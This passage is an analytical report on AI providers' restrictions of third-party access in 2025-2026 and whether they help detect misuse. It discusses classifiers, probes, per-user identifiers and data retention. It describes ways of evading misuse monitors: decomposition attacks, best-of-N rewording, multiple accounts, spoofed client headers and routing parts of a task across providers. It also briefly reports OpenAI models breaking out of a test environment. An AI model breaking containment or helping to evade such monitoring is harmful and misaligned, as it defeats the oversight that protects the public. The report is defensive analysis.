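# Does restricting third-party access to AI models improve misuse monitoring?

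## The routes to an AI model and the restrictions of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, run their best AI models in data centres and do not hand out copies. Users send requests to the models over the internet and pay for the replies, directly or through someone else.

Many of those requests pass through another company's software. A programmer may use Claude inside another company's code editor. A firm may buy access through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, and a hobbyist may pay a website that offers hundreds of models behind one login. Since the middle of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have both narrowed these arrangements. Anthropic has cut off particular customers, blocked outside programs from its flat-rate subscriptions and excluded companies based on who owns them. OpenAI now requires services that pass on direct access to its models to apply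 for approval first. It defends the rule as a safety measure that keeps protections consistent wherever people reach its models.

That defence relies on the claim that a company that controls the routes to its model is better able to catch people who use it for harm. Whether that is true depends on what the company can see on each route. It also matters which of the restrictions had anything to do with detecting misuse.

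### How a request reaches a model

The simplest access route is the provider's own app, such as ChatGPT, Claude, or Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. The user opens an account with the provider and pays it directly, and every prompt is linked to that account. On business plans, the employer can also see this activity. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), administrators of a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace may be able to read and remove what their staff write and see logs of their use.

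Software reaches the model by a different route, the programming interface (API). A developer opens an account, receives a secret key and attaches it to each request. The provider bills the developer by the token, a small unit of text. If the developer builds an app for the public, prompts from the app's users reach the provider under the developer's key, and only the developer knows the users' names and card numbers. OpenAI requires its API customers to ensure that their end users follow the documentation.

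Customers can reach a model through a cloud reseller, such as Amazon's Bedrock service or Microsoft's Azure. The cloud company holds the customer's account, billing and usage records, and its contract with the model's developer determines how much of the traffic the developer sees.

Model routers and AI gateways are intermediaries that pass other people's requests on to a model. OpenRouter is the best-known router. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a column on a Chinese business site, it offers more than 300 models through one interface, takes a 5.5% fee on the money customers pay in, and serves over five million developers by the count of the investment firm a16z. Services of this type typically send all their customers' requests to the model's provider under one shared key. OpenAI then sees a single caller, as Huxiu points out, and if one customer abuses the model, OpenAI can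 act only against the whole key. Other gateways use accounts that the customer already has. Tempr, for example, sells a single endpoint that sits in front of a customer's own API keys and AI subscriptions. The provider still knows whose account it is serving, and Tempr keeps its own log of the requests.

The remaining route caused most of the disputes of 2026. A harness is the program around a model that sends it prompts, runs the tools it calls and repeats this until a task is done. Claude Code is Anthropic's own harness, and OpenCode is an open-source one written by outsiders. An outside harness can use an API key, which is billed by the token, or log in with the user's flat-rate subscription through OAuth, a standard method for letting one program use an account held with another company. VentureBeat explained that OpenCode logged in this way by sending headers that identified it to Anthropic's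 server as Claude Code. Anthropic still had the user's account, payment details, prompts and answers, but it lacked telemetry, the data that a client program reports about its own use beyond the prompts and answers.

| Route | Whose account the provider sees | Who can log prompts and answers | Who holds the user's payment details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | The user's or the employer's | Provider, sometimes the employer | Provider |
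| App built on the API | The app developer's | Provider and app developer | App developer |
| Cloud reseller | Depends on the contract | Cloud company, and the provider if the contract allows | Cloud company |
| Router with a shared key | The router's | Provider and router | Router |
| Gateway with the user's own key or plan | The user's | Provider and gateway | Provider, plus the gateway for its own fee |
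| Outside harness on a subscription | The user's | Provider and harness | Provider |

Routes can also be combined. EasyRouter, which the Chinese entrepreneur Fu Sheng launched in May 2026, resells more than 40 models, and Huxiu considers the possibility that it buys some of them through cloud companies. If so, a request could pass through an app, a router and a cloud before reaching the model, and each layer would further separate the account the provider sees from the person typing. With a shadow API (an unauthorised reseller that does not disclose how it obtains the model), the account the provider sees may be stolen.

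### Misuse, monitoring and the arithmetic of detection

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid weapons development, malicious hacking, fraud, election interference and the sexual exploitation of children, among other things. These are misuse in the ordinary sense of using a model to hurt other people or break the law. The policies also forbid academic dishonesty, real-money gambling and "unsolicited safety testing", so a breach does not necessarily harm the public. A company that reports how many violations it caught may be counting both breaches that harm the public and breaches that don't.

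Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, harms the provider's business before it harms anyone else. But OpenAI gives a safety reason for banning it, arguing that training on its outputs can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. That argument has some force when the capability is dangerous, but much less when a rival wants a model for routine tasks such as writing invoices. The ban covers both cases if the new model is meant as an alternative to OpenAI's. It seems fair to treat distillation as a commercial matter unless a company shows which dangerous capability it fears will spread.

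Monitoring here means finding misuse among the requests a model receives. Automated classifiers score prompts and answers, other systems look for odd patterns in logins, payments and traffic, and human reviewers examine what these systems flag and decide whether to warn, suspend or report. "Monitoring" can also mean watching for misbehavior by the model itself. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it monitors its models across most internal and external uses. The announcement followed an incident in which OpenAI's own models broke out of a test environment. The two kinds of monitoring may rely on the same logs, but they are separate jobs, and the restrictions on third parties concern misuse by customers.

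Two ratios, recall and precision, describe how well monitoring works, and three counts go into them. Write TP for the cases of misuse that it flags (true positives), FN for the misuse that it misses (false negatives), and FP for the innocent cases that it flags by mistake (false positives). Then

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall is the share of actual misuse that monitoring detects, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are actual misuse.

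Recall and precision can diverge widely. In an invented example, a provider has a million accounts, and a thousand of them belong to people who misuse the model. Monitoring flags 900 of the thousand, so recall is 90%. It also mistakenly flags 1% of the 999,000 innocent accounts, or 9,990. Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged accounts belong to misusers, so precision is about 8%. If better information about customers cut the mistaken flags from 1% to 0.1% of innocent accounts, precision would rise to about 47% with no change in recall. Because misuse is rare, most of the benefit of knowing customers better may come from flagging fewer innocent ones.

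With the same figures, recall could rise without the provider detecting any more misusers. Suppose the hundred misusers whom monitoring missed all came through one gateway. If the provider closes it and they carry on with another company's model, recall on the provider's own traffic rises to 100%.

It also matters whether detections are counted by key or by person. If 5,000 people share a router's key and five of them are fraudsters, flagging the key counts as one correct detection, but banning it would also cut off 4,995 bystanders.

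### Anthropic's cut-offs, June 2025 to May 2026

Windsurf, a code editor with built-in AI, lost most of its access to Claude in June 2025. VentureBeat reported that Windsurf had less than a week's notice that Anthropic was "cutting off nearly all of our first-party capacity" for the Claude 3 family of models. Windsurf removed Claude for free users, promoted Google's Gemini as a substitute, and let people keep using Claude with their own API keys. Paying users got direct access back some weeks later. Press reports at the time named OpenAI as Windsurf's likely buyer, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told TechCrunch that it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Neither reason concerns what Windsurf's users were asking the model to do. The API key option also suggests that their prompts were not the issue, since they could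 still send the same ones from the same editor through their own accounts.

In August 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. OpenAI had been using Claude to benchmark its models and compare their responses on safety questions, according to people who spoke to Wired. Anthropic treated this as a breach of its commercial terms, which forbid customers from building a competing product with Claude or training competing models on it. It told Wired that it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluation, which it described as standard industry practice.

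In January 2026, developers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost the access to Claude they had through Cursor, another code editor. VentureBeat quoted a memo in which xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was applying a new policy to "all its major competitors". Cursor kept its own access and continued to offer Claude to its other customers. So Anthropic could block one customer, with an intermediary's help, without ending access for the intermediary's other customers.

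The restriction that affected the largest number of ordinary users came in the same week. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that around 9 January, OpenCode, Clawdbot and similar programs stopped connecting to users' Claude subscriptions. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, confirmed that the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". Subscriptions still worked in Claude Code itself, and third-party programs could still use the metered API, which Shihipar named as the supported method.

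Shihipar's reasons were about maintenance and support. The imitation clients produced unusual traffic and sent none of the telemetry that Claude Code sends, which made it hard for Anthropic to trace bugs, answer questions about rate limits or help the users affected. When an imitation client failed, users blamed the model.

Many developers suspected that the real reason was money. The top subscription cost $200 a month, and one user on the forum Hacker News reckoned that a month of heavy use could easily cost more than $1,000 at API prices. VentureBeat similarly argued that Claude Code limited the pace of work, whereas an outside harness could run coding loops all night. The web developer Mark Jaquith objected that subscribers faced the same usage limits whatever program they used, so Anthropic should not have cared. But a flat price covers its costs only if most subscribers stay well below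 their limits, and running a program overnight brings them closer to those limits.

The design of the block suggests that missing telemetry was not also a safety concern, because Anthropic was steering people towards using OpenCode with an API key, which sends no Claude Code telemetry either. Some users did lose their accounts because the disguised traffic set off Anthropic's abuse filters, and the company had to lift the bans. Unfamiliar clients were producing false positives, so blocking those clients would plausibly have raised the filters' precision. However, Shihipar treated the bans as an unintended effect of the rollout and did not offer them as a reason for the block.

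One of the workarounds may have left Anthropic knowing less about who was using Claude. Before January, each OpenCode user had a personal Claude subscription tied to a name and a payment card. OpenCode's team responded to the block with a $200 tier called OpenCode Black, which reportedly sent traffic through an enterprise API gateway. Customers who switched to it used Claude through a business account instead of their own. OpenAI worked with OpenCode to let people use their ChatGPT subscriptions in it, and publicly endorsed support for outside tools.

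In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscriptions cover OpenClaw, the new name of Clawdbot. It partly reversed itself in May, when it announced a separate monthly credit that subscribers could spend on outside harnesses, as Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* described. Anthropic said the new terms suited the way most people use Claude. Axios attributed the change to limited computing power. Someone typing by hand may get through a few hundred prompts a day at most, but a coding agent left to run alone can make thousands of requests, and Anthropic had been struggling to keep enough capacity for the coders who favoured it. A credit meter is a sensible way to manage capacity but would not be a sensible way to prevent misuse, since a fraudster with credit left is as dangerous as one without a meter.

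OpenAI has since introduced "Sign in with ChatGPT", which its terms of November 2026 describe as a way for developers to connect a user's ChatGPT account, including some of its features, to their own tool, app or website. The user shares identifying details with the tool, and the account stays with OpenAI. A provider can therefore know who a user is even when that user runs an unofficial program.

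### The two rules of November 2026

Anthropic's next restriction was based on ownership. On 8 October 2026, the company announced an update to its usage policy that took effect on 12 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that the policy bars all use of Claude in regions that Anthropic does not support. It also bars any entity with its headquarters or legal seat in such a region, and any entity majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations from one, wherever it operates. For example, a Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is barred.

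Anthropic called the update a clarification of existing policy. It had introduced the ownership test in September 2025, citing mainly national security. It argued that governments such as China's can compel companies under their control to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that such companies could put Claude to military use. It also raised distillation and competition with American firms. Enforcing the rule requires Anthropic to verify who its customers are and who owns them, which banks call "know your customer". It can do this without reading any prompts. Better customer records may help investigators later, but the rule excludes a company before it has done anything.

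OpenAI's rule is the most directly relevant to monitoring. The company published it on 21 October 2026 with an announcement listed on its *Safety* news page as "Broad access through consistent standards", and it took effect on 20 November. The two-sentence policy requires anyone who runs "a model-access intermediary platform" or another service through which third parties directly access OpenAI's models to first obtain OpenAI's review and approval. An application does not need approval solely because it uses the models to power its own features.

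EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reported that the announcement names model routers and AI gateways as examples and requires approved partners to keep their safeguards up to OpenAI's standard, investigate possible abuse, deal with the problems they find and coordinate their enforcement. Huxiu reads the last duty as a shared blacklist, so that a user banned by one reseller cannot simply sign up with another. The announcement also mentions safety identifiers, pseudonymous codes that let OpenAI tell a reseller's end users apart without learning who they are.

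According to Huxiu, OpenAI's reasoning distinguishes protections inside the model from protections around it. Training makes the model refuse certain requests wherever someone runs it, and a reseller cannot remove those refusals. Fraud detection, key management, logs, human review and abuse investigations operate outside the model, and their effectiveness depends on how well the model's provider can see who is calling. A router with a shared key leaves the refusals intact but hides individual users from many of the outside protections. This description seems right for routers of this type, and if it is, the rule addresses a real gap.

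The approval rule exempts apps, even though an app developer's key, like a router's, hides thousands of people from OpenAI. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* defines "deployers" as organisations that serve models or AI-based applications to end users, which puts a router that only forwards requests in the same group as the maker of a homework app. There is a reasonable case for the approval rule to treat them differently, because a homework app wraps each question in its own instructions and limits what a user can get out of the model, while a router passes on whatever arrives. But many products fall between the two, such as a general chat app that adds few instructions and gives its users nearly the whole model. The policy does not specify whether that counts as direct access. It also does not specify how it applies to a gateway whose customers bring their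 own keys, though the words "enables third parties to directly access" seem broad enough to cover one.

OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) states that existing agreements still apply, including any express permissions in them, so a large reseller with a contract may notice little change. The policy sets no criteria for approval and no time limit for a decision. In the announcement, OpenAI promises to base enforcement on documented behaviour and risk, and to reconsider a restriction if a partner's conduct or safeguards change enough to address the original concern.

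OpenAI has tried prior approval before. The changelog beneath its policies records an "App Review" process in March 2022. By October developers no longer had to wait for approval, and in November OpenAI dropped app registration altogether, announcing that it would "instead" look for violations with a mix of automated and manual methods. The company thought then that monitoring could replace deciding in advance who might connect, but four years later it holds that monitoring needs such decisions, at least for intermediaries. It may well have learned something in between from larger resellers or more capable models, though it has not published evidence that shows what.

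### Which reasons rest on monitoring

There are seven restrictions to sort, not counting the May credit, which loosened an earlier limit. In the table, "stated" means that the reason comes from the company, its terms, or an affected customer's account of its policy. "Inferred" means that the reason is an interpretation by journalists or users.

| Restriction | Misuse monitoring | Telemetry and support | Capacity and price | Competition | National security |
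|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, June 2025 | | | Stated | Stated | |
| OpenAI's API access, August 2025 | | | | Stated | |
| xAI through Cursor, January 2026 | | | | Stated | |
| Harnesses posing as Claude Code, January 2026 | | Stated | Inferred | | |
| OpenClaw on subscriptions, April 2026 | | | Inferred | | |
| Ownership in unsupported regions, November 2026 | | | | Stated | Stated |
| Routers and gateways to OpenAI, November 2026 | Stated | | Inferred | Inferred | |

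One of the seven restrictions is based on misuse monitoring. The January block could generously be counted as half a case because of the abuse filters. The reasons for the other five would be the same if nobody had ever used Claude for fraud. Most of the restrictions were therefore not safety policy, and Anthropic was not using safety as a cover for them, since it gave commercial or technical reasons for most of them.

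Huxiu offers a different explanation for OpenAI's rule from the one OpenAI gives, arguing that resellers were taking OpenAI's business. Some fill "account pools" with stolen accounts, split subscriptions and free credits, and sell access at 5% to 30% of the official price. Huxiu argues that OpenAI could have shut down the resellers but chose to license them because they reach customers OpenAI cannot easily serve, take over part of the work of policing those customers, and can watch for distillation. Huxiu admits that the last point is conjecture, and much of the rest is inferred from who benefits. The distillation point has some support, since the same policy revision tightened the wording on training rival models, and routers carry the bulk traffic that distillation requires.

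A rule can have a commercial motive and still improve detection, so the better test is whether it requires things that monitoring needs. The clearest case is b.ai, a router that the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun launched in May 2026. By early July it had more than two million users and had handled as many as 18.7 billion tokens in a day. Its selling points were login by blockchain wallet and anonymous payment. A service that does not know its customers will struggle to investigate them or to keep a banned one from returning with a new wallet. Huxiu expects b.ai either to rebuild itself or to give up OpenAI's models. For b.ai at least, the approval rule requires a change that is relevant to misuse. Huxiu considers OpenRouter, which the payments company Stripe agreed in August to buy for a reported $7.5 billion, the router best placed to pass the review. For a company of that kind, the approval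 rule may change little about what OpenAI can see and may mostly keep smaller competitors out.

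## How control of the route could help detect misuse

Providers monitor misuse in steps. They score single prompts, add up the scores for each account, link accounts, investigate suspicious cases, and warn or block whoever is responsible. Control of the route helps at a given step only if it gives the provider something it would otherwise lack.

A provider that runs a model on its own servers handles every prompt and answer, whether the user types into ChatGPT or a third-party program. In most cases, then, control of the route mainly adds telemetry from the client program and knowledge of who the user is. Identity appears to be much more useful than telemetry, and how long the provider keeps the text may matter as much as either.

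### Checking single prompts and answers

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two safety classifiers for other companies to use, also describes OpenAI's own checks. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers over the traffic. These have high recall, so they miss little but presumably also flag a lot of harmless text. A slower model called Safety Reasoner then judges the flagged text against a detailed taxonomy. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power. Both stages work on text that OpenAI already has, regardless of which program sent it.

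Separate classifiers for prompts and answers are now standard for the most capable models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), but those that read text can add significant delay and cost. A cheaper method is to use a probe, a small classifier applied to the model's activations, which are the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on more than a million labelled pieces of agent sessions. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces in their test. A monitor that used Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7%. Running the probe on one extra graphics processor cut the model's output speed by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users.

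Only the company running the model can read its activations, and on some routes that may be a cloud company rather than the provider. A router or an outside harness handles only text. Monitoring activations, the better of the two methods, therefore works on every route the provider serves itself, and closing one of those routes would not improve it.

Agents are harder to monitor because much of their work happens on the user's computer. But the harness normally sends each command's result back to the model with the next request, so the provider receives it too. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of such exchanges. Some contained decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of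 0.95 on these attacks. AUC is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The same monitors had poor timing. In one transcript, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The usual measures would count a flag at message 71 as a detection, even though the data had already been sent. Pramod and colleagues therefore counted a detection only if the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of its goal. By that standard, every monitor did poorly on decomposition attacks. The monitors' transcripts included the tool results, so missing data from the client program does not explain the failure.

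The record a provider receives can have gaps. A harness can shorten the history it sends with each request, and a user can run a program the model wrote without reporting the result. An official client might record that the program ran. The checks can also differ by route. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the safeguards on its API differ from those in Codex, the company's own coding tool.

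The format of requests can also affect monitoring, no matter who wrote the program that sends them. OpenAI has a separate system that monitors for misbehaviour by the model itself. It can stop a conversation automatically only if the requests use a feature that links them together. If requests to the same interface are unlinked, the system can only alert the customer, and it does not cover OpenAI's Chat Completions interface at all. Catching people who misuse a model likewise requires the provider to know which requests belong together. Third-party harnesses can link their requests as well as official ones can, so a provider could get this visibility by requiring the format and letting anyone write the program.

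Telemetry also comes from a computer that the misuser controls. OpenCode passed as Claude Code by sending the right headers, and a determined criminal could also fake the telemetry or switch it off. Telemetry may still catch careless people, and traffic that is labeled as Claude Code but arrives without its telemetry is worth checking. But Anthropic could detect that mismatch even if it allowed outside programs, as long as the legitimate ones identified themselves by name.

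### Adding up signals for each account

One suspicious prompt is often weak evidence of misuse, so providers look at how suspicious results accumulate. On its Azure service, Microsoft considers how often a customer's prompts and answers set off the classifiers and how severe the content is. It also looks for signs of intent, such as repeated attempts to jailbreak the model, or trick it into answering requests it would otherwise refuse.

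Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much judging users instead of prompts helps detect misuse. They took dangerous questions that carefully trained models refuse and broke them into innocent-looking parts. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a ready-made safety classifier, did little better than guessing on the separate parts, with an AUC of 0.60. They then simulated users with between 10 and 400 past queries, selected up to 30 of each user's most suspicious ones, and had a language model judge the user from those. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With a smaller model they had trained for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. An attacker who mixed in enough harmless queries could still significantly raise the false-positive rate of every classifier they tried.

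*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) found a larger gain. It compared detectors on 336 scenarios. Some were ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and others were attempts to assemble something harmful, such as a phishing kit, over several sessions. A detector that judged each session alone had a recall of 44.6% and a precision of 96.2%. The paper's own method, also called Magnet, combines everything that one user ID has obtained, and it had a recall of 75.0%.

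To use Magnet, experts first list the components of each type of attack. Phishing might require a page that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. For each session, a language model reads the answers and fills in a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each component that the answers supplied. If v₁ is the row for a user's first session and vₙ the row for the latest, Magnet combines them with a logical OR:

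V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

Magnet sets a component's entry in V to 1 if any of the user's sessions supplied that component. It flags the user once V contains a set share of the components of any one attack. Adding harmless sessions does not reset these entries to 0, so a user cannot hide what they have already collected that way. However, Magnet can only find attacks that experts have described in advance.

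Magnet's higher recall appears to have come with roughly twice as many false alarms as the session-by-session detector produced. Its reported scores imply a precision of about 95%, almost the same as the other detector's, but it flagged many more cases in total.

The gains in both studies came from the text and a stable code for each user, not from telemetry. Brown and colleagues explicitly assume that the provider can trace all of a user's queries back to that user. This is true on every route where the user has an account with the provider, but not when a router uses one key for many users, unless the router also passes on information that tells them apart.

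A shared key can hide one user's misuse among other users' requests. Suppose 1,000 people use a router, and 999 of them send 20 ordinary requests each in a day. The provider's classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of these 19,980 requests, or about 20. The remaining user is a misuser, and the classifier correctly flags 10 of their requests. The provider therefore counts about 30 flags on the key, when about 20 would be normal.

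A rise from 20 flags a day to 30 on one key is hard to act on. If false flags occur independently, a key that averages 20 a day will reach 30 or more by chance on about one day in 46, so a provider with thousands of such keys would get false alarms every day. If the misuser has been active from the start, the provider will see no rise, because the key's average is already 30.

Counting flags by user makes the misuser much easier to spot. In this example, an ordinary user gets a false flag about once in 50 days, while the misuser gets ten in one day. A threshold of three flags a day would catch the misuser and would wrongly catch one of the other 999 users less than once in two years. Actual results would be worse because real false flags are not independent, since a toxicologist or a security researcher will set off the classifiers repeatedly. The difference is still large enough that a code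 for each user is probably the most useful thing a router can give a provider.

OpenAI's safety identifiers are codes of this kind. In its *Safety best practices*, OpenAI asks developers to create one by hashing the user's name or email address, which converts it into a string from which the original is hard to recover. OpenAI recommends these identifiers for products in which individuals interact with a model, but does not require them.

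Gateways can also pass on the codes. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how customers of its gateway can send one for each end user to providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A provider can therefore tell end users apart even when they share a key. This requires the intermediary's cooperation, which OpenAI's approval rule could help to secure, but it does not require fewer intermediaries.

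### Linking accounts

A person who expects a provider to add up signals can open several accounts. Isak and Dressman assume that their attacker does not do this, and they name payment instruments, device fingerprints, authentication tokens and IP addresses as links that would be harder to spread across accounts. (A device fingerprint is a combination of hardware and software details that tends to identify one machine.)

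The route makes the most difference to which identifying details the provider receives. When a user deals with the provider directly, the provider has the payment card and IP address, whichever program the user runs. A device fingerprint generally requires the provider's own app, or at least its login page. When a user goes through a router, the router's company has the card, and the provider normally receives the IP address of the router's server. Three accounts at a router that share one stolen card could therefore look like three unrelated people to the provider, even if each has its own safety identifier.

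Detecting stolen accounts may be the strongest argument for an official client. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that such theft is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Knowing the customer's identity does not help much, because the name on the account is the victim's. A client that reports device details could help by revealing a sudden change of machine. However, companies that use the API usually connect through software they wrote themselves, so the provider has to rely on changes in IP address, timing and content.

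Intermediaries can also have information that providers lack. Isak and Dressman warn that an attacker could send each part of a task to whichever company's model is least likely to recognise it. Each provider would have only a fragment, and if all the parts went through one router, only the router's company would have all of them. A provider that pushes customers off routers and onto its own app loses any chance of help from that company.

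### Investigating the flagged accounts

Because misuse is rare, even an accurate monitor will flag mostly innocent accounts. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which misuse its model, and its monitor flags 90% of the misusing accounts and 0.1% of the innocent ones. It will flag 90 misusing accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so its precision is 90/1,090, or about 8%.

Now suppose the provider gains an extra signal, perhaps from payment records or its own client. Using it, the provider clears nine out of ten innocent accounts but also clears five misusers. Recall falls to 85%, and precision rises to 85/185, or about 46%.

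| | Text alone | With the extra signal |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers flagged | 90 | 85 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | About 1,000 | About 100 |
| Precision | 8% | 46% |
| Misusers found in up to 200 random reviews | About 17 | 85 |

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the provider does with the flags. If it has enough staff to investigate every flag, it catches five fewer misusers with the shorter list. If its investigators have time for only 200 cases, they will find about 17 misusers in a random 200 from the longer list, but they can check the whole shorter list and find 85. If the provider bans flagged accounts automatically, using the extra signal leaves five more misusers active but prevents about 900 innocent customers from being banned.

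The tenfold reduction in false flags is an assumption, and a provider that defends a restriction on these grounds ought to be able to supply the real figure. Knowing who users are could plausibly reduce false flags that much for crimes such as fraud, where payment records are informative. A reduction that large seems less likely for biological misuse, because a malicious biologist may have a valid credit card.

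Published test scores do not show what share of flags would be correct in real use, because misuse is much more common in the test sets. Pramod and colleagues make this point about benchmarks, so they report recall at a fixed false-positive rate of at most 10%. Magnet's precision of about 95% also comes from a balanced set of scenarios. If half of them were attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a million accounts would produce about 36,000 false flags alongside 75 correct ones. A provider could set a stricter threshold to reduce false flags, but recall would then be lower than in the experiment.

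Providers review flags before acting on them. On Azure, an AI model usually reviews flagged material first, and Microsoft may bring in a person if the automated review is inconclusive or unavailable. Customers with highly sensitive data can apply for "modified abuse monitoring", under which Microsoft's staff do not look at their prompts. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review, but does not say by how much. Anthropic similarly says it uses human reviewers because they can confirm real misuse and clear false positives.

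Reviewers can read a flagged exchange from any program if the company has kept the text, but they may know less about the sender when the request comes by an indirect route. A request for a working exploit might come from a security firm testing its own systems, and a verified business account helps the reviewer determine whether it does. If the request arrives under a router's key, the reviewer has to ask the router's staff who sent it.

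### Warning and blocking

OpenAI introduced graded penalties for API customers with GPT-5 to stop people from obtaining hazardous information. It may currently restrict safety identifiers linked to suspicious activity in biology or chemistry. If a user may be breaking the rules, OpenAI can delay the answer while it runs more checks, and withhold it if the checks fail. Once it has established a violation with high confidence, it blocks the safety identifier completely, and it currently has no way to unblock one.

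The customer's whole organisation can also lose access to the model. If its traffic repeatedly reaches a high risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email, then cuts off access if this continues beyond a stated period, usually seven days. Similarly, in cybersecurity cases, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the whole organisation if it sends no safety identifiers. If it does send them, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. This gives intermediaries a good commercial reason to send identifiers even though OpenAI does not require them.

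However, a person whose identifier is blocked can open a new account with a new email address, which produces a new identifier with no history. OpenAI therefore tells its customers to have controls that prevent blocked users from coming back. It also lets developers send a session ID for visitors who have not logged in, and that identifier may last no longer than the visit.

In the shared-key example, suppose the misuser opens ten accounts and sends one harmful request from each. The provider then sees ten codes with one flag each, among about 20 ordinary users who also have one flag each, so it can identify the misuser hardly any better than it could without codes. Even if b.ai, the router that sold anonymous access through crypto wallets, sent a correct code with every request, OpenAI would gain very little, because a banned customer would only need another wallet. OpenAI advises developers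 to require a login, and says asking for a credit card or an identity card reduces the risk further.

OpenAI cannot easily tell from the requests whether an intermediary's codes belong to distinct people, or whether the intermediary keeps banned customers out. Prior approval could help because OpenAI can ask for evidence before it grants access and withdraw approval if the evidence proves false. Codes alone also do little to stop a banned user from moving to a second intermediary. If one intermediary hashes email addresses and the other hashes internal customer numbers, the same person will have two unrelated codes. To coordinate a ban, the two companies would have to agree on a common method for generating codes or exchange information about their customers.

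### What zero data retention changes

Comparing requests over time requires a record of them. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, which may include prompts, answers and classifier results. Approved customers can have zero data retention, which keeps their content out of the logs. OpenAI then holds those customers responsible for making sure their users follow its policies.

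OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that, under zero data retention, the existing safety systems evaluate each interaction individually. OpenAI can still block a suspicious request, and it can limit a user or organisation whose suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a threshold, so it evidently keeps some count of flags. But it cannot reread earlier requests that looked harmless when they came in.

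Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Either conversation could be innocent, but together they may point to a planned attack. If neither triggers a classifier, the count of flags stays at zero. Isak and Dressman measured 44.6% recall for single sessions and 75.0% for combined ones, which gives a rough idea of how much recall could be lost under zero retention. They did not measure zero retention itself, and a Magnet-style system might be able to store its ones and zeros and discard the text.

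Anthropic responded by limiting zero retention. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30 days of retention for the company's most capable models since 9 June 2026. Anthropic's reasons include "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same prompt hundreds of times until a version gets past the model's refusals. The rule covers Anthropic's apps, its API and the cloud resellers. In a risk report that Axios quoted, Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike the rule but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. Companies usually avoid annoying their largest customers, so the rule is some evidence that Anthropic considers the stored text valuable.

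Whether Anthropic retains prompts and answers can matter more for detecting misuse than which client program sends them. Businesses with the right agreement have been able to use Claude Code with zero retention, and the June rule kept this option for less capable models. Anthropic retains prompts and answers from consumer plans. A hobbyist who ran OpenCode on a personal subscription in December 2025 therefore presumably left Anthropic more text to search for misuse than a bank that used Claude Code with zero retention. The January block stopped the hobbyist from using OpenCode this way but did not change the bank's arrangement.

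Both companies have since developed ways to compare requests without keeping the text themselves. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, runs automated checks across related interactions. The content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys the customer holds. OpenAI's staff receive only an alert's category and severity, which they can use to decide on a penalty. Anthropic's system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, analyses a rolling window of traffic that can be stored in the customer's cloud account. Until that system is ready, Anthropic has let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two of the models under its June rule, with zero retention.

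Under Anthropic's system, flags go straight to the customer, whose staff investigate them. This should work well if a bank's credentials have been stolen or one of its employees is planning a fraud, since the bank wants to know and its staff can identify the person. It would work badly if the customer itself were misusing the model, because the flags would go to the suspect. Anthropic restricts the system to eligible organisations, which should reduce this risk. It is also working to support third-party services whose customers are eligible.

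OpenAI can withdraw zero retention for particular models from particular customers if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then review content that the classifiers flag, whatever program the customer uses. But OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first, so a customer who was deliberately misusing the model would have time to stop or go elsewhere.

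## Where restricted users go: unauthorised resellers and open-weight models

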